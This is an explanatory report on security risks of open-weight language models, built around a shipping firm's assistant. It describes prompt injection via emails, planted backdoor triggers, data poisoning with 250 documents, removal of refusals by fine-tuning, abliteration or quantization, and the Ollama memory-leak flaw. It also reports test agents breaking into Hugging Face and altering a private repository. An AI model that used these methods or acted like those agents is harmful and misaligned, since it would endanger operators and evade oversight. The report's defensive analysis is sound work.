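Evaluators also handle filters and other system-level safeguards differently, which adds to the confusion. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch theirs off for the contest, while CAISI left them on in 2026. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the models from local copies of the weights in its 2025 tests. That can hardly be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are secret, so it doesn't settle whether those models had their filters on. Gray Swan also turned off written reasoning for most models but left it on for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the rerun of Kimi K2 suggests that this setting can change the result by several percentage points.

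To isolate openness, researchers would have to keep the model the same and change only what attackers can do with it. They could give one model the same instructions, tools and filters throughout, and recruit attackers of similar skill with equal time and money. All of them would write emails for a hidden copy of the shipping firm's assistant, which they couldn't question, but they would prepare in different ways:

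| Group | Access while preparing |
|---|---|
| Service | Questions through a paid account that the developer monitors and can close |
| Private copy | Unlimited questions to a sealed copy, with no access to the parameters |
| Weights | The full model file |

Comparing success between the private-copy and service groups would measure how much unobserved rehearsal helps attackers. Comparing the weights and private-copy groups would measure how much attackers gain from gradients and anything else they can learn from the parameters. Hofer and colleagues came closest to the second measurement when they ran GCG and TAP on the same model, but they didn't let an attacker with the weights combine the two methods.

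The experiment would need to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of attempts per group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average success rate and d is the difference that researchers want to be able to detect. Telling a rate of 3% from one of 4% would take about 5,400 attempts per group. That assumes the attempts are independent, which they wouldn't be if a few skilled people made most of them. In the Gray Swan contest, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the number of participants would matter more than the number of attempts.

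Even this design, which tests a single model, would miss a possible indirect effect of openness. The developer of a closed model can watch attacks on its customers and use them to train the next version, while a developer that publishes its weights sees little of what happens to the copies. Over time, this could make open-weight models less robust than closed ones. To detect that effect, researchers would have to run the same adaptive tests on successive releases from several developers and compare the developers that publish their weights with those that don't.

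## Can the downloaded model, or the server that runs it, be tampered with?

An attacker can alter a model at any step between its developer and the operator's server. So far the shipping firm's model has been the one its developer released, and outsiders could reach it only through news pages, feeds and email. Someone who changes the model file or gets into the server can tamper with the model's answers directly, without having to mislead it through those sources. The firm can check fairly reliably whether a file has changed since the developer published it, and it can refuse files that run code when opened, but it has no comparably reliable test for harmful behaviour that the model has learned.

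### From the developer to the firm's server

The shipping firm may well not run the exact files that the developer uploaded. If it lacks the memory for a full-size model, it might look for a copy compressed to four bits per parameter. This compression, called quantization, rounds each parameter to one of a few permitted values. In *Silent Brothers*, a survey of internet-connected servers by SentinelLABS, a security company's research arm, 4-bit formats made up 72% of the model copies observed and 16-bit formats 19%.

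The firm might instead choose a variant that someone has fine-tuned for logistics. Either way, it receives a model file in one of several formats, a chat template that sets how the software lays out a conversation for the model, and a separate program to run the model.

| Step | What an attacker could alter | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | The parameters, through poisoned training data or a stolen developer account | A hash or signature reveals changes made after signing, but not poisoned training data |
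| Converted or compressed copy | Any parameter, during the conversion | Repeating the conversion from the original files and comparing the results |
| Fine-tuned variant | Any learned behaviour | Testing it against the original model, though this can easily miss a backdoor |
| File format | Code that runs when software opens the file | A scan for code, or a rule to accept only formats that can't contain any |
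| Chat template | Extra instructions, or conditions that insert them | Comparing its text with the developer's template |
| Serving software | The program, its settings or the model it loads | Signed updates, a connection test from outside, and a hash check at each start |

Compression rounds the stored numbers throughout the file, so the compressed copy's hash won't match the developer's. Different weights can also round to the same value. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, 0.06 and 0.14 both become 0.1. An attacker can exploit this to publish weights that behave well at full precision but badly once compressed. The firm should therefore test the copy it intends to run, even if others have tested the original.

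Fine-tuned variants are harder to check because their parameters are supposed to differ from the original model's. Comparing the two confirms that someone changed the model but doesn't show what the changes do.

A chat template is a short program that places the markers around the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's question. Templates can contain conditions, so an attacker could write one that adds a line to the operator's instructions whenever a certain ship's name appears. The weights would be identical to the developer's, and anyone who tested them with a clean template would find nothing wrong. A person can usually read a template in a few minutes, but may not think to look. Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware, uses GGUF as its standard format, and a GGUF file can hold the template along with the weights.

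### Code in the file, behaviour in the numbers

Many older model files use a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and the software that opens it carries them out. An attacker can add an instruction that starts another program on the firm's server as soon as an employee loads the model.

Newer formats such as safetensors remove this possibility. A safetensors file lists the name, type and size of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, so the software has nothing to execute. GGUF files also hold data rather than pickled programs. An attacker would need to find a bug in the software that reads the file, as happened with the Ollama flaw described below.

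Storing the weights in a safe format doesn't protect against malicious code in other files in the same download. The security firm HiddenLayer reported a repository on Hugging Face that impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copied its description almost word for word and included a loader script. On Windows machines, the script fetched software that stole login details. A repository's popularity isn't reliable evidence of safety either. This one reached first place on the site's trending list with about 244,000 recorded downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer considered the numbers almost certainly inflated.

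Safetensors does not protect against backdoors in a model's learned behaviour, because they consist of the same kind of numbers as its knowledge of geography and the format preserves both exactly. A virus scanner won't detect them either, because the file contains no malicious code. The firm can open such a file safely and still get false answers about berth 4 from the model.

### Triggers that arrive with the news

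Live sources let an attacker who has planted a backdoor in the model supply the trigger themselves. If the assistant read only what dispatchers typed, the attacker would have to wait for one of them to type the trigger by chance. Suppose the firm's copy of the model has a backdoor that makes it report every berth as open whenever its context contains the name of an invented ship, the *Corvane Star*. The attacker emails the operations inbox to ask about the *Corvane Star*'s delay at berth 4. When a dispatcher next asks about the berth, the retriever selects this email along with the port authority's closure notice, and the assistant answers that berth 4 is open.

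A filter for commands would miss this email, as it would miss a forged notice. The email also doesn't claim that the berth is open, so it doesn't contradict the official notice as a forged one would. The retriever still has to select the text containing the trigger, as with any planted passage, but the attacker can help by surrounding the trigger with ordinary text about the berth.

An attacker can use a date as the trigger without publishing anything, because many assistants receive the current date with their standing instructions. The model would pass every test that used an earlier date. A headline also works if the attacker writes it or picks an event that the press is certain to report. The attacker has to avoid common triggers, which would appear in the firm's own tests and reveal the backdoor, and very unusual ones, which might make a person suspicious of the email.

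### The 250-document study

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without altering the model file, because developers train models on text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many planted documents this takes. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

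In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that means planting 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could manage. Souly and colleagues suspected that the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the data.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination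 three times, for a total of 72 models.

To detect gibberish, they used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each token given those before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers compared the models' outputs for 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

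With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for all four model sizes by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. Additional clean text did not weaken the attack. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

Smaller experiments had similar results. The researchers resumed training from a published intermediate version of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Someone who fine-tunes a model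 on data from outside contributors could therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it, although Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how feasible it is to poison such data.

Anthropic notes in its account of the study that an attacker could put a trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve the page. At the shipping firm, one email containing the trigger could make the model answer with gibberish whenever the retriever selected that email. Dispatchers would notice gibberish at once. A backdoor that made the model report a closed berth as open would do more harm, but the study doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough to create one. It also didn't test backdoors that make an agent misuse its tools.

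The largest model in the experiments also has less than 1% as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Earlier studies found that some backdoors survive safety training, but the researchers describe those studies as inconclusive.

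Getting the documents into the training data is probably harder than writing them. Anthropic argues that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could add more poisoned text by making that page longer. The developer can also inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned text. But the developer has to find 250 documents among many millions, and Carlini and colleagues' work on Wikipedia suggests that some short-lived edits do end up in training data.

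Closed models can also acquire backdoors from the web text they are trained on, but outsiders can search an open model's published weights for backdoors that its developer missed.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

Ordinary tests usually miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. Even when Souly and colleagues tried strings that resembled their triggers, the models mostly behaved normally. In the fine-tuning experiments, a backdoored model also performed about as well as a clean one on standard language tests, so its benchmark scores would not have revealed the backdoor.

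An operator with the weights can search for a backdoor trigger by trying strings systematically and looking for sudden changes in the output. At 1,000 tests a second, a machine could try every token in Beam's vocabulary in under three minutes. Trying all of the roughly 23 billion possible two-token triggers would take about nine months, and trying all the three-token ones would take more than 100,000 years. These estimates also assume that the backdoor works with whatever text surrounds the trigger in the test.

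A practical search has to narrow the possibilities. Models sometimes memorise unusual passages from their training data, so an investigator can prompt a model to reproduce such text and check whether a poisoned example comes out. The investigator can also use the attackers' gradient search, with a suspicious output as the target. This works better if the harmful output is easy to recognise, as gibberish would be. "Berth 4 is open" would be harder to recognise as harmful, because the assistant should write that sentence on most days.

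The shipping firm could also give the same passages to a second model from another developer and investigate when the two disagree. A backdoor added to one download is unlikely to be in the other. This check is weaker against poisoned web pages, because both developers may have trained on them. Souly and colleagues call for more research on filtering data before training and detecting backdoors afterward. Until these methods improve, a search that finds no backdoor is only weak evidence that the model has none.

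### What a signature proves

A developer can sign a model so that operators can check where the files came from. The developer computes a hash of the files and combines it with a private key, a secret number, to produce a signature. Anyone can then check that signature with the matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash(files))

valid or invalid = Verify(public key, hash(files), signature)

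Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so the check fails. A plain hash on the download page gives less protection than a signature, because someone who takes over the developer's account can replace both the hash and the files. That person would also need the private key to forge a signature.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed these exact files. The firm still has to confirm that the key belongs to the developer and not to an imitator with a similar name. Files signed with a stolen key will also have a valid signature.

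The signature also doesn't prove that the model is safe. If poisoned web pages gave the model a backdoor during training, the developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored weights, and the signature would still verify for every operator. A signed record of the training data and each processing step would help investigators trace the backdoor, but someone would still have to recognise the poisoned documents.

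Compressing a model also changes its file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. A volunteer who publishes a 4-bit copy can sign it, but that signature can only confirm that the file is the one the volunteer published. To trace its copy back to the developer, the firm would have to download the signed originals and compress them itself. It should also repeat the hash check whenever its server loads the model, because an intruder could replace the file months after a successful download. Customers of a closed model can't make any of these checks and have to trust the developer's controls.

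### Hosted files and the July 2026 breach

Independent checks are most useful when someone has broken into the site that hosts the files. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, which raised the question of whether they had altered any of the models people download.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It also said it had verified that its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. The statement about the models is weaker, because a company can find no evidence of tampering without having verified every file.

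The company later gave a more definite account in a detailed timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and concluded that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a change to one of Hugging Face's private source code repositories. The agents modified the code and opened a draft request to merge it, but the change was never merged, released or deployed to a production system. Together, these accounts give no reason to think that the shipping firm's download was altered. If the firm had recorded the developer's hashes before the break-in, it could also check this by downloading the files again and comparing their hashes with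 the recorded ones.

### Counting exposed servers

A clean model file gives little protection if strangers can send commands to the server. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys recorded 7.23 million observations of publicly reachable Ollama servers, covering 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. They reported the results in January 2026.

A scanner counts a host when an internet address answers its request with a reply that looks like Ollama's. The total includes every host that replied at least once during the 293 days, so it is much larger than the number online at any moment. About 36% of the hosts appeared only once. Another 13%, or roughly 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76% of the observations. Home internet connections often change address, so the scanner could count the same machine several times.

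An earlier one-day count by Censys illustrates how much the result depends on the method. *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts in September 2025. More than half were in one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of the hosts there offered 49 or more services, which is very unusual for an ordinary server. The researchers suspected that many were honeypots, decoys that security teams set up to attract and study attackers. They removed every host with more than 45 services and then sent two harmless questions to the rest.

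| What the researchers counted | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Seen more than 100 times in 293 days | about 23,000 |
| Found in one day in September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Left after removing likely honeypots | 10,600 |
| Answered at least one of two questions | 1,500 |

Only about one in seven of the remaining hosts answered. Some of the others may have timed out, so the number of servers that a stranger could use on a given day is probably above 1,500, but certainly below 175,108.

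Over 48% of the hosts in the longer scan advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS describes these hosts as configured to act on other systems, and considers tool access combined with weak authentication the most severe risk it found. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Ollama reports whether a model can write tool calls, and a separate program usually carries them out. A hobbyist who downloads such a model would be counted in the 48% even if nothing was connected to it.

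The scans show that outsiders could connect to these servers, but not that anyone broke in or altered a model. If the shipping firm's server were among them, a stranger might use its computing power, question the model about any documents connected to it, or replace the model that the assistant loads. Only the firm's own records could show whether that had happened, and an outsider who noticed the exposure might not know whom to warn. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network or provider for 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on how it classified them.

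Sources disagree about whether Ollama is open to other machines by default. SentinelLABS reports that it accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes a setting to open it to the internet. Cyera, which discovered the flaw described next, reports that Ollama listens on all network connections by default. They may be describing different ways of installing the program. The firm can check its own server by trying to connect to it from outside its network.

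### The Ollama memory leak

In May 2026, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* disclosed a flaw that let strangers read the memory of an exposed Ollama server without a password. The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. The cause was a missing check in the code that compresses uploaded models.

A GGUF file lists how many numbers each block contains, and Ollama did not check that count against the data. If a file listed a block of one million numbers but contained only 1,000, Ollama kept reading past the end of the data into whatever was next in memory. At two bytes per number, that would be about two megabytes of other material. Ollama then saved this material as part of the new model, and the attacker could use Ollama's ordinary feature for publishing models to send the result to another server, completing the attack in three requests.

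The leaked memory could contain users' questions, the operator's standing instructions, the results of tool calls, and keys for other services. At the shipping firm, it might include cargo lists and the login for the operations inbox. The attacker didn't need to alter the model or prompt it to reveal anything, so training it to resist injected instructions would not have helped. Customers of a closed model don't run this kind of server, although the developer's servers can have flaws too.

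Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, but its advisory doesn't explain how it counted them. The company sells data security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. But its description of the cause is specific, and so is the fix, which checks the declared number of values against the actual data before compression starts. The flaw affects versions before 0.17.1, according to the official description quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026).

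Cyera advises operators to install the update, block outside access to the server and require a login for every request. Updating doesn't undo earlier leaks, so operators of exposed servers should also replace their keys and passwords. If the shipping firm updated Ollama but kept the old inbox password, someone who had stolen it could still delete the terminal company's email about berth 4 before the assistant collected it.

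## Which built-in safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards trained into it, so whether a safeguard survives depends mainly on whom it restrains. Refusals to write malware or help with a weapon restrain the person running the model, who may want to remove them. The same person has reason to keep the model's resistance to injected instructions, because it protects them from outsiders, such as a competitor who emails a shipping firm's assistant telling it to send out cargo lists.

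Anyone with the model file can remove its refusals or its resistance to prompt injection, but only from their own copy. Someone who wants malware can download a model, remove its refusals and use it to write the malware. A competitor that removes the injection resistance from its own copy gains nothing directly, because the copy that reads a firm's inbox is on that firm's server. People remove refusals on a large scale. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

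The two protections can overlap. If a planted email tells the assistant to send phishing messages to every customer, a model with its refusals intact may decline because the task is harmful, even if it doesn't notice that the instruction came from an outsider. An operator who picks a variant without refusals, perhaps because the original declined too many legitimate questions, may lose this protection. Refusals would do little against the cargo-list email, since forwarding a document is ordinary office work.

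### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, after it has acquired most of its knowledge. The dangerous knowledge an attacker wants is therefore usually already in the model, and the attacker only has to remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make that fine-tuning fail.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe two leading methods. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates harmful fine-tuning while the developer is still training the model, and minimises

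loss = average over simulated attacks of L(attack(θ))

Here θ is the model's parameters, attack(θ) is those parameters after a short simulated attack, and L is high if the attacked model is more likely to give a harmful reply than a refusal. Ordinary safety training evaluates the model as it is, whereas TAR evaluates the attacked model and adjusts the original parameters to make the attack less effective. A separate term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

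The other method, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful replies and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones, both taken with respect to the parameters. An attacker's training step of size η moves the parameters against g_h, which changes the loss on harmless text by roughly

change ≈ −η × (g_h · g_b)

SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions. Their dot product is then negative, so each of the attacker's training steps raises the harmless loss. With a dot product of −2 and a step size of 0.01, the increase would be about 0.02 per step. The attacker would get a model that complies with harmful requests but is bad at everything else.

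### What the tests found

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Some attacks used further training on harmful examples, one altered the model's internal activity, and two used only harmless training data. The researchers tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result, as a determined attacker would. They excluded any result in which the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by more than 10%, because a model that agrees to everything but can't answer properly is of little use for causing harm.

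Replies to harmful requests scored from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, but tampering doesn't account for all of that, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack.

A published TAR version of Llama 3 8B had a worst-case score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary version. It also scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, while the ordinary version scored 0.45. Some of that drop came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. TAR may therefore seem resistant partly because the model also gives worse answers to harmful questions.

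Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning a defence called Booster for this attack cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. That might help a company whose training data accidentally contains a few bad examples, but an attacker with the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps. Most of the models were small, but size gave no obvious protection in limited tests of larger ones, where Llama 3 70B reached a harm score of 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88.

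TAR and SEAM defend against further training, and Kuo and colleagues tested whether an attacker could succeed without it. One of their attacks, abliteration, edits the parameters to remove an internal signal associated with refusing. The table shows the share of harmful prompts from the BeaverTails test set that produced an answer another model judged harmful. For the edited models, a prompt counts if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. The last column shows accuracy on a general knowledge test before the edit.

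| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers, no attack | Harmful answers after the edit | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% |

Allowing 96 tries overstates the attack's success, though not by much for SEAM. With only ten versions of the edit, chosen in advance using other prompts, the attack still worked on 70% of prompts against SEAM and 15% against TAR.

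TAR's figures are less certain than SEAM's. On another test set, HarmBench, the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack on TAR. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails, the edit succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. In the same experiment, harmful fine-tuning succeeded for 76.6% of prompts on the undefended model, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. Three other defences, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster, also lowered the rate, but it stayed well above that of an unattacked model.

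Kuo and colleagues then added simulated edits to the training, much as TAR adds simulated fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, this cut the success rate of fine-tuning to 43% and of the edit to 67%. A person who can try either attack would still usually get a harmful answer.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the same gap between claims and outside tests. Researchers often report that their new defences resist thousands of harmful training examples or more, but independent testers have generally broken even the best defences within several hundred training steps. A few thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

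Few developers say whether they test for this before release. The same paper reviewed the documentation available in October 2025 for ten widely downloaded model families released that year. Only OpenAI reported adversarially fine-tuning its model, gpt-oss, before release, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may have run tests without reporting them, and the review predates the leading models of late 2026.

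Testing a finished model only before any further fine-tuning can miss the difference between a weak defence and a better one. In a small experiment in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), models with three different defences all refused every harmful prompt at first. After harmful fine-tuning, one kept half of its refusals, while another kept 20% in one run and 40% in a repeat.

### How an operator can lose protection it wants

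The shipping firm could accidentally make its assistant easier to hijack. Suppose it fine-tunes the model on three years of dispatch records to teach it the firm's abbreviations. The records contain nothing harmful, but training on harmless data can weaken refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness scores rose substantially in three models, to between 0.20 and 0.30, after one pass through a set of ordinary requests and answers. The scores use the same kind of scale as TamperBench.

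*DataShield* (2026) offers a partial explanation. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B still represented harmful and harmless requests differently, but its internal activity had shifted towards compliance. A general shift towards doing as asked would be a risk for an assistant that reads strangers' emails, because it could follow instructions hidden in them. However, both studies measured refusals, so they don't show whether injection resistance weakens in the same way.

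Compression can also change a model's behaviour. In the scan of exposed servers described earlier, most of the model copies were 4-bit versions. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit copies and found shifts in opposite directions. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the compressed Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. The compressed Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get round its refusals, down from 45.0%. But it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it hadn't become better at judging harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

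Kaya also made random changes to the weights, equal in size to those compression causes. On average, these had almost no effect, whereas scaling the real rounding error up or down changed behaviour almost in proportion. The effect of compression therefore depends on how a particular method rounds a particular model's weights. A popular alternative 4-bit format did not alter the behaviour of either of the two models that had changed.

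In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested another version of Qwen3-4B. A 4-bit copy complied with 19% of 300 unsafe requests, compared with 14.67% for the original. The difference is only 13 answers and could be chance. Compliance with requests to deceive rose more clearly, from 42.67% to 53.67%. Another compression method reduced compliance with unsafe requests to 11%.

Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to check whether a model's safeguards survive compression. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the model that best kept its accuracy on one medical exam after 4-bit compression also had the largest drop in refusals on a medical safety test.

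When the shipping firm runs injection tests on the original model and on its own fine-tuned, compressed copy, a few differences between the results won't prove much. In Kaya's study, even mild 8-bit compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went both ways and left the overall rate about the same. The firm needs enough test emails to compare overall hijacking rates.

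A malicious redistributor is another exception, because they want to remove the protection from someone else's copy. They could weaken the injection resistance or add a backdoor, and *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) examines backdoors in models trained to resist injection. Testing the download may not be enough, so the firm would have to test again after fine-tuning. *All-in-One* (2026) describes a behaviour planted in Llama 3.1 8B that the user's own fine-tuning can switch on. After 100 steps of training on Wikipedia text, the model inserted the attacker's content 71% of the time, but training on programming examples didn't trigger it.

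An operator may also knowingly give up some protection if it makes the model less useful. *Heads of Security* (2026) found that SecAlign, a form of training against injection, could make a model treat a user's later instruction as material for an earlier one. For instance, after a question about Thai food, the model wrote a recipe for pad thai when the next input specified chocolate chip cookies. The paper proposes a competing defence, so there was an incentive to find such faults. But a dispatcher who asks about berth 4 and then about berth 7 would soon complain if the assistant kept answering about berth 4, and the firm might switch to a model that follows new instructions more reliably.

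This protection is incomplete even when it is left in place. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Meta's SecAlign 70B blocked every direct injected command but carried out some that took effect later in the conversation. By then, the planted text was part of the conversation history, which the model treated as trusted.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspect documents. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and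 restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

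This is still a modest barrier in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power, but didn't measure how hard. They also tested multiple-choice knowledge in small models without chat training, which falls far short of measuring whether a current model could help someone build a weapon.

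Filtering training data appears to work for specialised facts and much less well for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier models trained without toxic text, which didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Neither writing a toxic reply nor obeying a command in an email requires rare knowledge, so removing examples of such commands from the training data would be unlikely to make the shipping firm's assistant safe.

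*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tries to build in safe behaviour by training a model from the start to reflect on safety. Under harmful fine-tuning, the model's rate of unsafe answers stayed low, while the rates of two comparison models rose above 75%. But the testers mixed a few safety examples into the harmful training data and prompted the model to begin its reflection, neither of which a real attacker would do.

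A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can still read the missing facts in a live source. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each one with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well, even though they had never learned the facts. Circuit breaking reduced their ability to use the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. However, every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

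A developer's claim that a model lacks certain dangerous knowledge applies only to the model on its own. Once someone connects it to a search engine or a folder of papers, the model can use whatever they contain. With an open-weight model, the operator decides what to connect, and the developer can't prevent it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could benefit from this by giving only trusted customers access to a database of sensitive research.

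It is uncertain how much a filtered model with search would help a malicious person. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the help may be limited, because the person could use the same search tool directly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without the background knowledge might also search badly. It reports no known direct test of this in large models.

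The shipping firm's assistant has to accept facts from its context, because its training data can't include whether berth 4 is open this morning. The same ability defeats filtering, and a developer can't train it away without making the assistant useless. The model will use a planted fact in the same way as a genuine one.

### Why a fix doesn't reach saved copies

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that outside evaluators found excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b was receiving more than three million downloads a month.

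Even after a developer publishes a corrected version, the shipping firm's server still loads whatever file is on its disk. The developer has no list of the people who saved the old file and cannot replace their copies.

Because the firm's copy has been fine-tuned and compressed, staff would have to repeat both steps on the corrected release, rerun the injection tests and check that the new model still calls the firm's tools correctly. If the firm relies on a volunteer's compressed copy, it must also wait for the volunteer to make a new one. Every variant built on the old model keeps the flaw until someone rebuilds it.

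Operators who hear that a new version resists injection better have a reason to install it, but if a new version refuses more harmful requests, the people it is meant to stop will keep the old one. Publishing an injection fix may also help attackers for a time, because they can compare the two versions, work out which planted texts work on the old one, and send them to firms that haven't upgraded.

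The firm can shorten that period by recording which original model it started from, what data it fine-tuned on and how it compressed the result, so that it can rebuild its copy from those records. While it rebuilds, it can change the software around the model the same day, for example by blocking emails from the assistant to outside addresses.

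## How can an operator stop hidden instructions from causing harm?

An operator can make hidden instructions less likely to work by training the model to ignore them and by filtering what it reads, but a persistent attacker can usually get past both. Limits that ordinary software enforces are more dependable because they apply whatever the model writes. At the shipping firm, such limits would determine which tools the assistant can use, where its emails can go and which actions need a dispatcher's approval. A line in the standing instructions is also worth adding because it takes almost no effort, though Reflection tested Beam's version only against a fixed message.

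### Reserved markers for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tried to give language models something close to the separate channel that databases have. The operator's software passes the instruction and the data separately to a small program, which joins them with markers made of reserved tokens. The program deletes any copies of these markers from the data so that an outsider can't forge them. It repeats the deletion until none are left, because removing one marker can join the text on either side into a new marker.

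The model then has to learn to follow instructions only in the part marked for them. Chen and colleagues started from ordinary training examples. Each had an instruction and a good response, and some also had data to which the instruction applied. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they added an instruction from a different example wherever there was data. Half of these additions began with a fake reply, as if the model had already finished its task. The correct response was always the answer to the original instruction.

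The researchers tested the method on two models with seven billion parameters, Llama and Mistral, by planting an instruction to print a certain word in the data of 208 tasks. The defence cut the highest success rate of any handwritten attack from 96% to at most 2%. Automated attacks succeeded more often. TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral, while GCG, which uses the model's gradients, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral even with the defence. The quality of the models' ordinary answers hardly changed.

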